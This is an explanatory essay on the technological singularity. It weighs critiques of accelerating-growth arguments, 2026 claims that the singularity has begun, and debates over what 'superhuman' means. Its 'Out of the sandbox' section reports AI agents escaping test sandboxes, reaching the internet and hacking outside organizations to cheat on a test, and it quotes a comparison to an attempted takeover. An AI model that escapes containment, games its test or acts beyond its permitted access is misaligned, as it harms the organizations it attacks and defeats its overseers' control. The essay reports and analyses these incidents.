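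In 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the law in an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They pointed out that it summarizes the past and, unlike a law of nature, could stop holding. They also argued that a singularity needs both fast hardware and software as capable as a human mind, and they thought that programmers could not write such software without a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works.

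Paul Allen and Mark Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow this progress. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to make the next advance, and the more complicated their theories become. Progress therefore slows as understanding deepens, whereas Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicts that it will speed up.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that many scientific laws, such as the laws of thermodynamics, are reliable even though they summarize the behaviour of many smaller events. He also thought that Allen exaggerated the complexity of the brain. The genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes, so, he argued, the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns.

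In the fifteen years since, developers have built systems that write software and prove theorems without first working out how the brain does it, which weakens one part of Allen's argument. They set up a general method of learning and supplied data and computing power, and nobody fully understands the resulting systems. This doesn't much support Kurzweil's answer either, because developers didn't build the systems by decoding the brain's repeated patterns.

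The brake might still apply to AI itself. Each new generation of models has more parts that have to work together, and a failure in any of them can hold up the rest. AI systems that do research might partly release this brake, since a single system can have specialist knowledge of many fields at once, which no person can. METR looked for obstacles of this kind at Anthropic and found no sign of any large enough to stop progress in the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

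### Modis: exponentials turn out to be S-curves

The forecaster Theodore Modis, who trained as a physicist, thinks Kurzweil mistook the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis had compiled one of the lists of historical milestones that Kurzweil used as evidence. In articles from 2006 and 2012, he argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced meadow multiply rapidly at first, then more slowly as the grass runs short, and their number levels off.

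The usual equation for this is dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the part in brackets approaches zero, and so does growth. Forecasting is difficult because the two curves look alike for so long. When x has reached a tenth of its ceiling, a pure exponential with the same start would be only about 11% higher. At half the ceiling it would be twice as high, and from that point the growth of x slows.

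Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argued that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. Computing passed from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and the combined curve kept rising. Modis answered that the combined curve must itself be a larger S-curve.

Modis is surely right that there is a ceiling somewhere, and even Chalmers's version of the argument allows for one. But the strength of the objection depends on the estimate of K. There will be no real explosion if AI levels off a little above human ability, but if it levels off a million times higher, the slowdown in the upper half of the S-curve won't help anyone living through the lower half. Fitting curves to historical milestones can't distinguish these cases, just as it couldn't confirm Kurzweil's exponential, because the ceiling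 has little effect on the early data.

Recent measurements fit Kurzweil's stacked curves, in which new methods take over from old ones, better than a single S-curve that has begun to flatten. Epoch AI's index was rising by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

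Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves with the data from 2023 onward. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, and across those three the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for each type of model. The self-accelerating loop of an intelligence explosion should instead give a curve that keeps bending upward. Some curves of that sort fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't rule out such a loop. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

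## Did the singularity begin in 2026?

In 2026 several of the best-known people in the technology industry said the singularity had begun. Their claim was premature under the standard definition, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself. But most of them were not using that definition, and some did not give one.

### What the speakers meant

In June 2025, a year before the others, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described a gradual change in which each new wonder soon becomes routine, and people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. He claimed only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, meaning that people were using AI tools to do AI research faster. He also expected, correctly, that 2026 would bring systems that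 could come up with new insights. *Thanks For the Memos*, a reply to the post, objected mostly to the word "gentle", arguing that things will go badly by default and that Altman was trying to reassure people who should be worried.

In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity and that "this is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). This is hard to reconcile with his 2025 post, which describes the singularity as happening "bit by bit", because a gradual process doesn't have a single moment.

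Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*) and repeated it on X in July. He didn't say what he meant, but his forecasts suggest that he doesn't think AI has surpassed people yet. On August 31 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding tasks that involve "shaping atoms". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that in April 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Even if Musk's new forecast is correct, AI has not yet reached the standard threshold for the singularity.

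Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, give the most exact date. According to Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, the company opened its spring conference by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity", counting from January 1. Explaining this to investors in August, the founders called the term fuzzy and said they had "simply" seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies (Stripe, 2026).

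Stripe told Kahn that, from January, the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled. New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump the company had seen, and the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage. Much of this growth seems to come from people working alone. The Nasdaq Economic Institute found that the number of one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. It credits AI agents that do work founders used to hire people to do.

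Stripe's claim has the best evidence, mainly because it is the most modest. One can accept every figure and conclude only that AI has made it much easier to start a company. The founders also concede that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe, so its customers aren't a fair sample of the economy. *The silicon god delusion* mocks the letter for discussing the singularity only as company formation, and asks whether we should imagine corporations as the superintelligent entities. Vinge would have agreed with the complaint, since he thought that a rush of new products without superhuman minds would not be a singularity.

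Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that we are at the "foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he says he uses the word for the current era, and that 2026 felt like its beginning because agents had started to work and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. He still puts AGI in the future, but 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, shows his estimate shortening from five to ten years away, to three to five in early 2026, and then to two or three in October. He also sets a high standard for AGI, and has proposed giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and checking whether it can work out, with no hints, what Einstein published in 1905.

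### Jack Clark's argument

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the only one of them to argue the case at length, in a lecture on October 17 to economists and central bankers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He uses "singularity" for a future in which AI makes science and technology advance so quickly that people struggle to keep up, and he believes 2026 brought convincing evidence that it has begun.

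Clark starts from the long fall in research productivity, which his audience knew well. He thinks AI can reverse it by adding researchers without the years a person needs to gain experience. He had introduced himself as one human being who needed almost forty years to gain the experience to give the speech. Later, in a passage that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* quotes, he asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself at once.

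His first evidence is that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He then argues that the gains will spread. Models that got better at coding also got better at attacking and defending computer systems, and he expects science and robotics to follow because mostly the same underlying models do all of these jobs. As signs that this has started, he cites mathematical problems that AI has helped solve, viruses and drug candidates that researchers have designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. Finally, he describes a loop in which better AI leads to discoveries that improve technology and infrastructure, which make it possible to build better AI.

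The lecture makes a good case that science will speed up, but a less convincing one that Vinge's singularity has arrived. Clark quotes Vinge for his definition, but the passage describes what happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. In Clark's picture of the near future, human scientists supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts, so people still drive progress. Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark* reports that in June, when pressed, he named 2028 as the year in which AI might start designing its own successors. He therefore dates the start of the singularity about two years before the self-improvement loop that Good and Vinge thought would cause it.

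Clark also described a "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output reaches about $44 trillion in 2030, up from $30.77 trillion. That is growth of 43% in four years, or roughly 9% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, though China grew about that fast for decades. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the model estimates what AI would allow the economy to produce but does not account for whether people who had lost their jobs could afford to buy it. According to an IMF staff note cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), the gains depend on infrastructure and on how widely people adopt the technology.

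### The proofs

The mathematics is the most impressive part of Clark's list. In the autumn an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The problem is whether their solutions always stay smooth, or whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity in the original, mathematical sense, blowing up in finite time as the function 1/(1 − t) does at t = 1. Clark also lists the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about which polynomial maps can be reversed, and several problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He adds that in many cases the AI had the core insight.

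Results like these are better evidence than exam scores. A model may have seen an exam question, or one much like it, during training, but the Navier–Stokes problem was unsolved, so there was no answer to see. Experts had been trying to solve it for generations, so for once "better than the best humans" has a fairly clear meaning.

Then, in October, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn describes mathematicians as profoundly shaken, with some grieving and others pointing out that it could take months or years just to understand the proofs. In this one field, AI is already producing results "faster than people can follow."

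Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. No human mathematician has ever come close to that, but the model made no progress on the rest.

EconoTimes mentions a preprint in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems. Progress in biology is harder to judge because drugs that researchers design with AI still have to go through human trials, which take as long as they did before.

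### Out of the sandbox

Just before the declarations in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and got onto the internet. It then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test it was taking. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its model Claude had also broken out of a test environment and hacked several outside organizations. If the singularity is the point where technology goes beyond human control, these incidents might seem to fit that definition.

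Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the attack looks like bad engineering. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he blames "incompetence on both sides" and says that the AI companies have little expertise in networks. Britain's financial regulator has run trading algorithms in a secure sandbox for years, and Crowcroft helped design a sealed system for confidential health data. He also isn't impressed by AI that helps to build AI, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Marcus makes a similar complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He says that a person at OpenAI started the test, that ordinary safeguards would have stopped the attack, and that people can still switch these systems off.

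Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were still trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Crowcroft explains how the agent got out, but not why it tried. The agent's reason worries Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. One can share Christiano's alarm and still agree with Jackson about the singularity, because a system can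 cause a great deal of damage while chasing a test score without being smarter than people or wanting anything of its own.

### Every point on the curve looks special

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects more generally to naming a date. He told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical point is not evidence that we are. He thinks we could only identify the singularity in hindsight.

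The mathematics supports his view. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year, and call today's level 1. Ten years ago it was about a thousandth, and in ten years it will be about a thousand. A chart drawn in 2016, with that year's level set to 1, would have looked exactly the same, almost flat before the present and steep after it. In symbols, e^(t+s) = e^t · e^s, so moving along the curve only changes the units.

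Altman had made the same observation in his 2025 post, writing that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He took it as reassurance that the singularity would feel manageable, while Seth takes it as a reason to ignore people who say it has started. Seth's conclusion is better supported, because a curve that looks the same from every point gives us no reason to pick 2026 over 2016 as the start.

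But his objection only works against a *steady* exponential. On a curve like 1/(1 − t), an observer could tell one place from another by timing the doublings. A change in the growth rate is therefore evidence that something is different, and Stripe's figures and the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's models are both evidence of this kind. We can't conclude from either that the rate will *keep* rising, because a single step up to a faster exponential would produce the same data. That faster exponential would then look just as special from every later point.

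### Better than experts, worse than children

The same AI model can be far better than every expert in one field and worse than a child in another, a pattern researchers call "jagged". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used the word when he said the company was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. The same report quotes Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, on models that solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with "some very dumb problems".

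AI's most obvious gap is in understanding the physical world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found his own company, told a summit in India in February that no robot can do what a cat can do. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports his explanation that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the amount of visual information a child takes in by the age of four. Language models do well where reasoning can be done in language, as in code, mathematics and law, but LeCun thinks they will never learn how the physical world works from text. He wants to replace them with "world models", which would predict the consequences of actions.

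The year's proofs don't count against that argument, because LeCun lists mathematics among the things language models are good at. They are harder to reconcile with his claim, in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, that current models aren't intelligent at all because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. An open conjecture is a new problem, since no one has solved it. The model had trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, but so had everyone who tried to prove the conjecture and failed.

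Today's AI also falls short of people at learning. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. AI did produce breakthroughs in mathematics that autumn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares using today's AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". ARC-AGI, a test made of unfamiliar visual puzzles, is meant to measure how well a system picks up new skills. On July 24 the best model scored 30.2%, while people generally score close to 100%. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may well be smaller now.

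In late 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks that AI should be able to do if it were as good as the best humans. They included writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In the summer of 2026, Marcus judged that AI could do no more than two of the ten. He made that count before Navier–Stokes, so it doesn't show whether he considers a Millennium Prize problem to be of Nobel calibre. He also notes that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly started hiring people again.

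If abilities are this uneven, there may be no single moment when AI surpasses us. Deep Blue passed the best human at chess in 1997, and OpenAI's model passed the best humans on some famous problems in 2026, but no machine has yet passed an ordinary person at tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. The singularity began about thirty years ago if surpassing us at one ability is enough, but it may be a very long way off if AI must surpass us at all of them. By the time AI passed us at the last ability, it would presumably be so far ahead at the others that "human-level" would be a poor description of it.

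However, AI's uneven abilities are not very reassuring if AI research is one of its strengths, because Good's loop requires only that skill. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, "the way it already has maths".

### The four claims against the evidence

The table sets the year's evidence against each of the four claims that go by the name "singularity".

| Claim | What would count as meeting it | Evidence in late 2026 | What is missing |
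|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the human level | AI matches or beats experts at nearly every cognitive task | AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated every expert | Learning on the job, common sense, understanding of the physical world |
| AI improves itself | AI designs better successors without people, and the gains don't fade | AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development tasks | Fully autonomous research, and proof that returns are high enough |
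| The future becomes unpredictable | Informed forecasts fail much more often, and because of AI | Experts keep moving their dates; mathematicians can't keep up with the proofs | Any measure of whether forecasts have got worse |
| Humans and machines merge | A person and an AI work as one system and can do more than a person with a good computer | People type and talk to AI | Almost everything |

AI meets none of the four in full. It has come furthest on the first, which it far exceeds in parts of mathematics. But the claim is about intelligence in general, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rightly argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success at particular tasks doesn't establish that. Their February essay was largely about benchmarks and would be harder to write now, but the gaps they had in mind, in reliability and in handling the unfamiliar, remain.

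The second claim, about recursive self-improvement, deserves the most attention. Bostrom sees its "first stirrings", and Altman's description of it as "larval" was fair in 2025. AI has since taken on a good deal more of the work of improving AI, but people are still involved.

Unpredictability is the hardest to judge. The Stripe founders wrote that many predictions by wise people have already proved wrong, and that the world is getting harder to predict. They gave this as a reason to stay private, and Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, take it to mean that the company has shelved any plan to list its shares. Hassabis's estimates are perhaps a better example. In less than a year, his date for AGI moved from somewhere in the 2030s to 2028 or 2029, which is a big revision for someone so well informed. On the other hand, Altman made a specific forecast for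 2026 that came true, which shouldn't be possible, even a year ahead, if the future is unpredictable.

Bostrom suggests that we might not notice when the singularity begins, just as someone who falls into a large black hole notices no change on crossing the event horizon, even though they can never come back. The comparison is a good warning against complacency, but it can't settle whether Altman is right, because we would notice nothing whether we had already crossed the horizon or would never reach it.

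## Is surpassing human intelligence the right test?

Some objections to the standard definition of the singularity don't depend on any forecast about AI. Some critics think "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. Others think the definition misrepresents what people are, or that it compares AI with individual minds when people achieve most things in groups.

### Is there a single scale?

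The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because intelligence is not a single dimension. If it were, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and we have no evidence that such a ranking exists. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is poor at most other things. Kelly expects AI to branch into many new kinds of mind, in "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". The Cambrian explosion was the burst of evolution, more than 500 million years ago, in which most major animal groups appeared.

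*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the best reply to the objection that intelligence has no single scale. It accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions, but compares it to playing center field, which takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. We don't need a single scale to say that every major league center fielder is far better at it than the essay's author, because they are better at every one of those skills.

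Mathematicians call this relation dominance. Suppose we could score a person and two AI systems on three abilities:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Tidying a kitchen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| AI system A | 10 | 8 | 1 | 6.3 |
| AI system B | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The person and system A have the same average. A is ahead if mathematics counts double, and the person is ahead if kitchens count double. Kelly's objection works here because "more intelligent" depends on weights that someone has to choose. But system B beats the person under any weights.

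Dominance is hard to achieve, though. If two minds were equally likely to be better at each of ten unrelated abilities, the chance that a particular one would be better at all ten would be 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance is much higher if the abilities tend to rise together.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, "general intelligence" or *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one such factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity that causes good performance or only a useful summary of the scores. The same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them.

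Krakauer ran the same analysis on AI models. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. On a set of four benchmarks, the share explained by one factor fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The drop could mean that AI is becoming more specialized, but the two groups contained only eight and four models.

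*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more data, covering 96 model configurations that were all scored on twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Much of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything, and the share fell by about 15 percentage points when Zhu removed the trend over time. When Zhu predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the others, using several factors worked slightly better than using one overall index, though some prediction methods gave the opposite result.

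AI abilities therefore rise together closely enough for a single index to be useful in comparing models. But neither study tested people, so their results can't be used to place people and machines on the same scale. System A's successors could improve at mathematics, writing and kitchen tasks at the same rate and still be worse than a person at kitchen tasks for years.

### Which tasks, and which humans?

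Recent definitions of superintelligence require a system to outperform humans at almost everything. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence as a general system with superhuman abilities in "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". That excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. The word "virtually" is useful because without it, a single skill at which humans remained better could keep a system from ever qualifying, but it also means someone has to decide which skills to ignore.

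*From AGI to ASI* also has to specify which humans it compares AI with, and it sets AGI at roughly the level of the median person. Good's machine had to surpass the cleverest person at everything, which is a much higher standard. A system could be better at mathematics than the median person and still not be useful to a mathematics department.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) avoids both choices on policy. It argues that AGI will have no clear finish line because AI's abilities are uneven. An AI system could threaten national security long before it could fold clothes. The paper argues that governments should instead watch for particular dangerous abilities, including fully autonomous AI research. This is sensible advice for governments, which need to know when to act and can leave it to others to decide whether AI is more intelligent than humans.

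In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue against using human intelligence as the standard. They argue that people seem general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. In their view, evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we then called those skills "general". Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but any good chess program beats him easily, so they consider him good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels".

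When LeCun made the same argument on a podcast, Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis thinks a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

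Both claims can be true, because one is about what a brain could do without limits and the other is about what it can do in a lifetime. The second matters more for the singularity, because a civilization that could in principle match AI, but would need a million years to do it, would fall behind in practice.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important we do, and can also do things we can't. Testing how fast a system learns is better than testing what it already knows, since a list of known tasks is never complete. But their definition still uses humans as the standard to beat, and someone still has to decide what is "important". Any definition meant to tell people when machines have overtaken them probably can't avoid this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) keeps human abilities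 as the key reference point for a similar reason, arguing that a system with all of them would mark a historic moment.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

The standard definition also requires AI to go on improving itself, and that requirement doesn't depend on measuring intelligence on a single scale. Chalmers anticipated the one-scale objection and restated Good's argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires only two abilities, G and H. G is any ability that makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that same ability, and programming might be an example. H is an ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises when G rises by enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then unless something intervenes, G will grow explosively and H will rise with it.

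The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that Chalmers had connected an unspecified quantity to an unspecified set of abilities by an "equally unspecified mathematical mapping function".

This complaint was fair at the time, but the ability to do AI research is now an obvious candidate for G, and Anthropic and OpenAI already try to measure it. H is still vague. Chalmers says that each ability needs its own argument, and that a link to G looks more plausible for doing science than for being happy. The link will also vary within science. Kelly calls the belief that progress needs only more intelligence "thinkism", and he points out that nobody will learn how cells age without experiments on living things. An explosion in programming ability could therefore produce a lot of new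 mathematics but, for some years, hardly any new medicines.

Kelly's objection that intelligence is not a single scale does not apply to this version of the argument. His own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. This is the loop Good described, and in this case Kelly evidently thinks it makes sense to call one mind greater than another.

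### Vallor: what "superhuman" does to "human"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the definition because of what it implies about people. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, how a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. According to her account in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Bengio interrupted, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" She realized that they disagreed about what people can do, not about what AI can do.

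She argues that "superhuman" means "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he can fly, but also because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do, only more intensely. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. Today's AI, in her view, has no feelings and no sense of its place in the world, so it lacks much of what makes us human. We can call it superhuman only if we have decided that being human consists of completing tasks. If people come to believe that, she thinks, they will value one another only for their output.

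Vallor argues that the definition of AGI has narrowed. The term used to mean a machine equivalent to a human mind, and IBM still describes AGI as having "a self-aware consciousness", but OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor sees this as a bait-and-switch that removes from intelligence everything without a market price.

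Someone who defends task-based definitions can accept most of what Vallor says about people. Chalmers's reason for measuring intelligence by behaviour alone still holds, because an AI system that could run a laboratory or an army better than any person would matter enormously whether or not it could enjoy an afternoon with a child. The forecast also doesn't depend on the word "superhuman". We can replace "superhuman at chess" with "better than people at chess" without changing the meaning, and chess players have used the first phrase for years without coming to think of people as chess computers.

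Vallor's criticism of OpenAI's definition is harder to answer. Bringing up a child takes a great deal of intelligence, but it would not count under that definition when a parent does it unpaid. The definition in *From AGI to ASI* is better in this respect because it covers human interests and activities in general. But Vallor also asks whether everything a human being does is a task, which is a good question about any definition of this kind. Playing with your child, for example, has no correct output. We can use a definition based on tasks to judge when machines outperform people at activities that have better and worse results, but people who use it should not claim that it covers other activities.

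Vallor's claim about harm needs evidence that she does not provide. She reports that when she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates likely language, someone usually answers, seriously, "But so are we." That is worrying, but it doesn't show that the word "superhuman" changed how anyone treats other people. She also says that employers have treated workers as inefficient machines since the start of the industrial age, long before AI.

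### Ito: extended intelligence

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, thought that comparing humans with machines was the basic mistake. *Resisting Reduction* (Ito, 2017) offers nature as a better model. In an ecosystem, living things exchange many "currencies", such as oxygen and glucose. No single currency can be exchanged for all the others, and feedback keeps the system roughly balanced. Modern companies pursue one currency, money, and try to grow without limit, which Ito compares to cancer. He sees belief in the singularity as the same worship of growth applied to computing. He says more computation doesn't make us more intelligent, "only more computationally powerful".

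Ito therefore proposes that we talk about "extended intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, meaning the intelligence of a system that includes people and machines. The designers of such a system are part of it and can't control it from outside, so he recommends "Humility over Control". He would judge the system by how well it flourishes, as measured by its health, resilience and ability to adapt, rather than by its size or power.

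This is attractive advice for designers, but it doesn't tell us whether to expect a singularity. "Extended intelligence" could describe a system in which machines extend what people can do, or one in which machines do nearly everything and people only give formal approval. Ito doesn't say how we would measure flourishing well enough to tell the two apart. He also describes corporations as arguably a kind of super-intelligence already, and complains that they have escaped society's control. If he is right, including people in a system isn't enough to keep it under control, since every corporation includes people.

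Like Modis, Ito trusts that growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He argues that nature regulates itself and that even pandemics run their course, but he admits that a pandemic might cause an extinction first. Growth levels off in that case too, so an S-curve does not guarantee that a species survives.

### Is the singularity a religion?

Ito calls the singularity "a new religion" whose followers expect a judgment day "when all curves go vertical". Kelly says something similar about superhuman AI, but the comparison predates both. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argues in detail that writers about robots and uploaded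 minds, like Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, promise an imminent end to the present world and a new one where people live on in better bodies.

The likeness is real, at least for Kurzweil, who gives a date, predicts that humanity will be transformed and expects people to overcome death. It is much weaker for Good, who offered no afterlife and worried about keeping the machine under control.

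A comparison like this can help explain why an idea appeals to people and why they hold on to it after a predicted date has passed. *Waiting for the Singularity* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November meeting, similarly argues that people's visions of AI's future come less from the technology than from how they imagine themselves. If that is so, we should check arguments for the singularity more carefully, especially when the people making them would gain eternal life if they were right.

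But the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1945, the claim that scientists had built a weapon able to burn whole cities in a flash would have fitted easily into a sermon on the last days, and it was correct. The comparison also applies to sceptics, since one who feels sure that nature always restores its balance may hold a comforting belief too.

It is more useful to ask whether someone would give up the belief if the evidence went against it. Ito claims that singularity believers argue more about when the curve goes vertical than about whether it will. That fairly describes some of them, and anyone who announces that the singularity has begun without defining it, but not Vinge, who named the years in which he expected it and described what the world would look like if it never came. The growth argument, unlike the book of Revelation, depends on quantities that economists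 can try to estimate and that could turn out too low to support it.

### The social intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) offer an alternative to the standard definition. They argue that the familiar picture of the singularity, in which a single huge mind raises itself to godlike intelligence, is "almost certainly wrong". They think intelligence explosions have happened before, and that each one created a new kind of group rather than a better brain.

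In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, an effect the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this shared intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. Large language models are the next stage, because developers train them on what all these people wrote down.

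Evans and colleagues conclude that "human scale" is an unclear standard because human intelligence already belongs to groups. They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents in shifting teams, with intelligence "growing like a city". If so, keeping AI safe depends more on building institutions for AI systems than on correcting each one as a parent corrects a child. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues suggest that AI systems with different roles could check one another in the same way. For instance, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software.

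Evans and colleagues' main evidence from AI is their earlier study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When these models work through a hard problem, their written reasoning often reads like a debate among people with different views who question and correct each other. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought". They report that the debate is part of the reason for the models' accuracy, which they tested by encouraging more of it. Nobody trained the models to reason like this, but the debate increases when developers reward a model only for right answers.

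The finding supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. A model that argues with itself is still one model, running on one company's computers. If a single system can get the benefits of debate by imitating one internally, it may not need a society around it. The result fits the "monolithic" mind the paper rejects at least as well as it fits the city.

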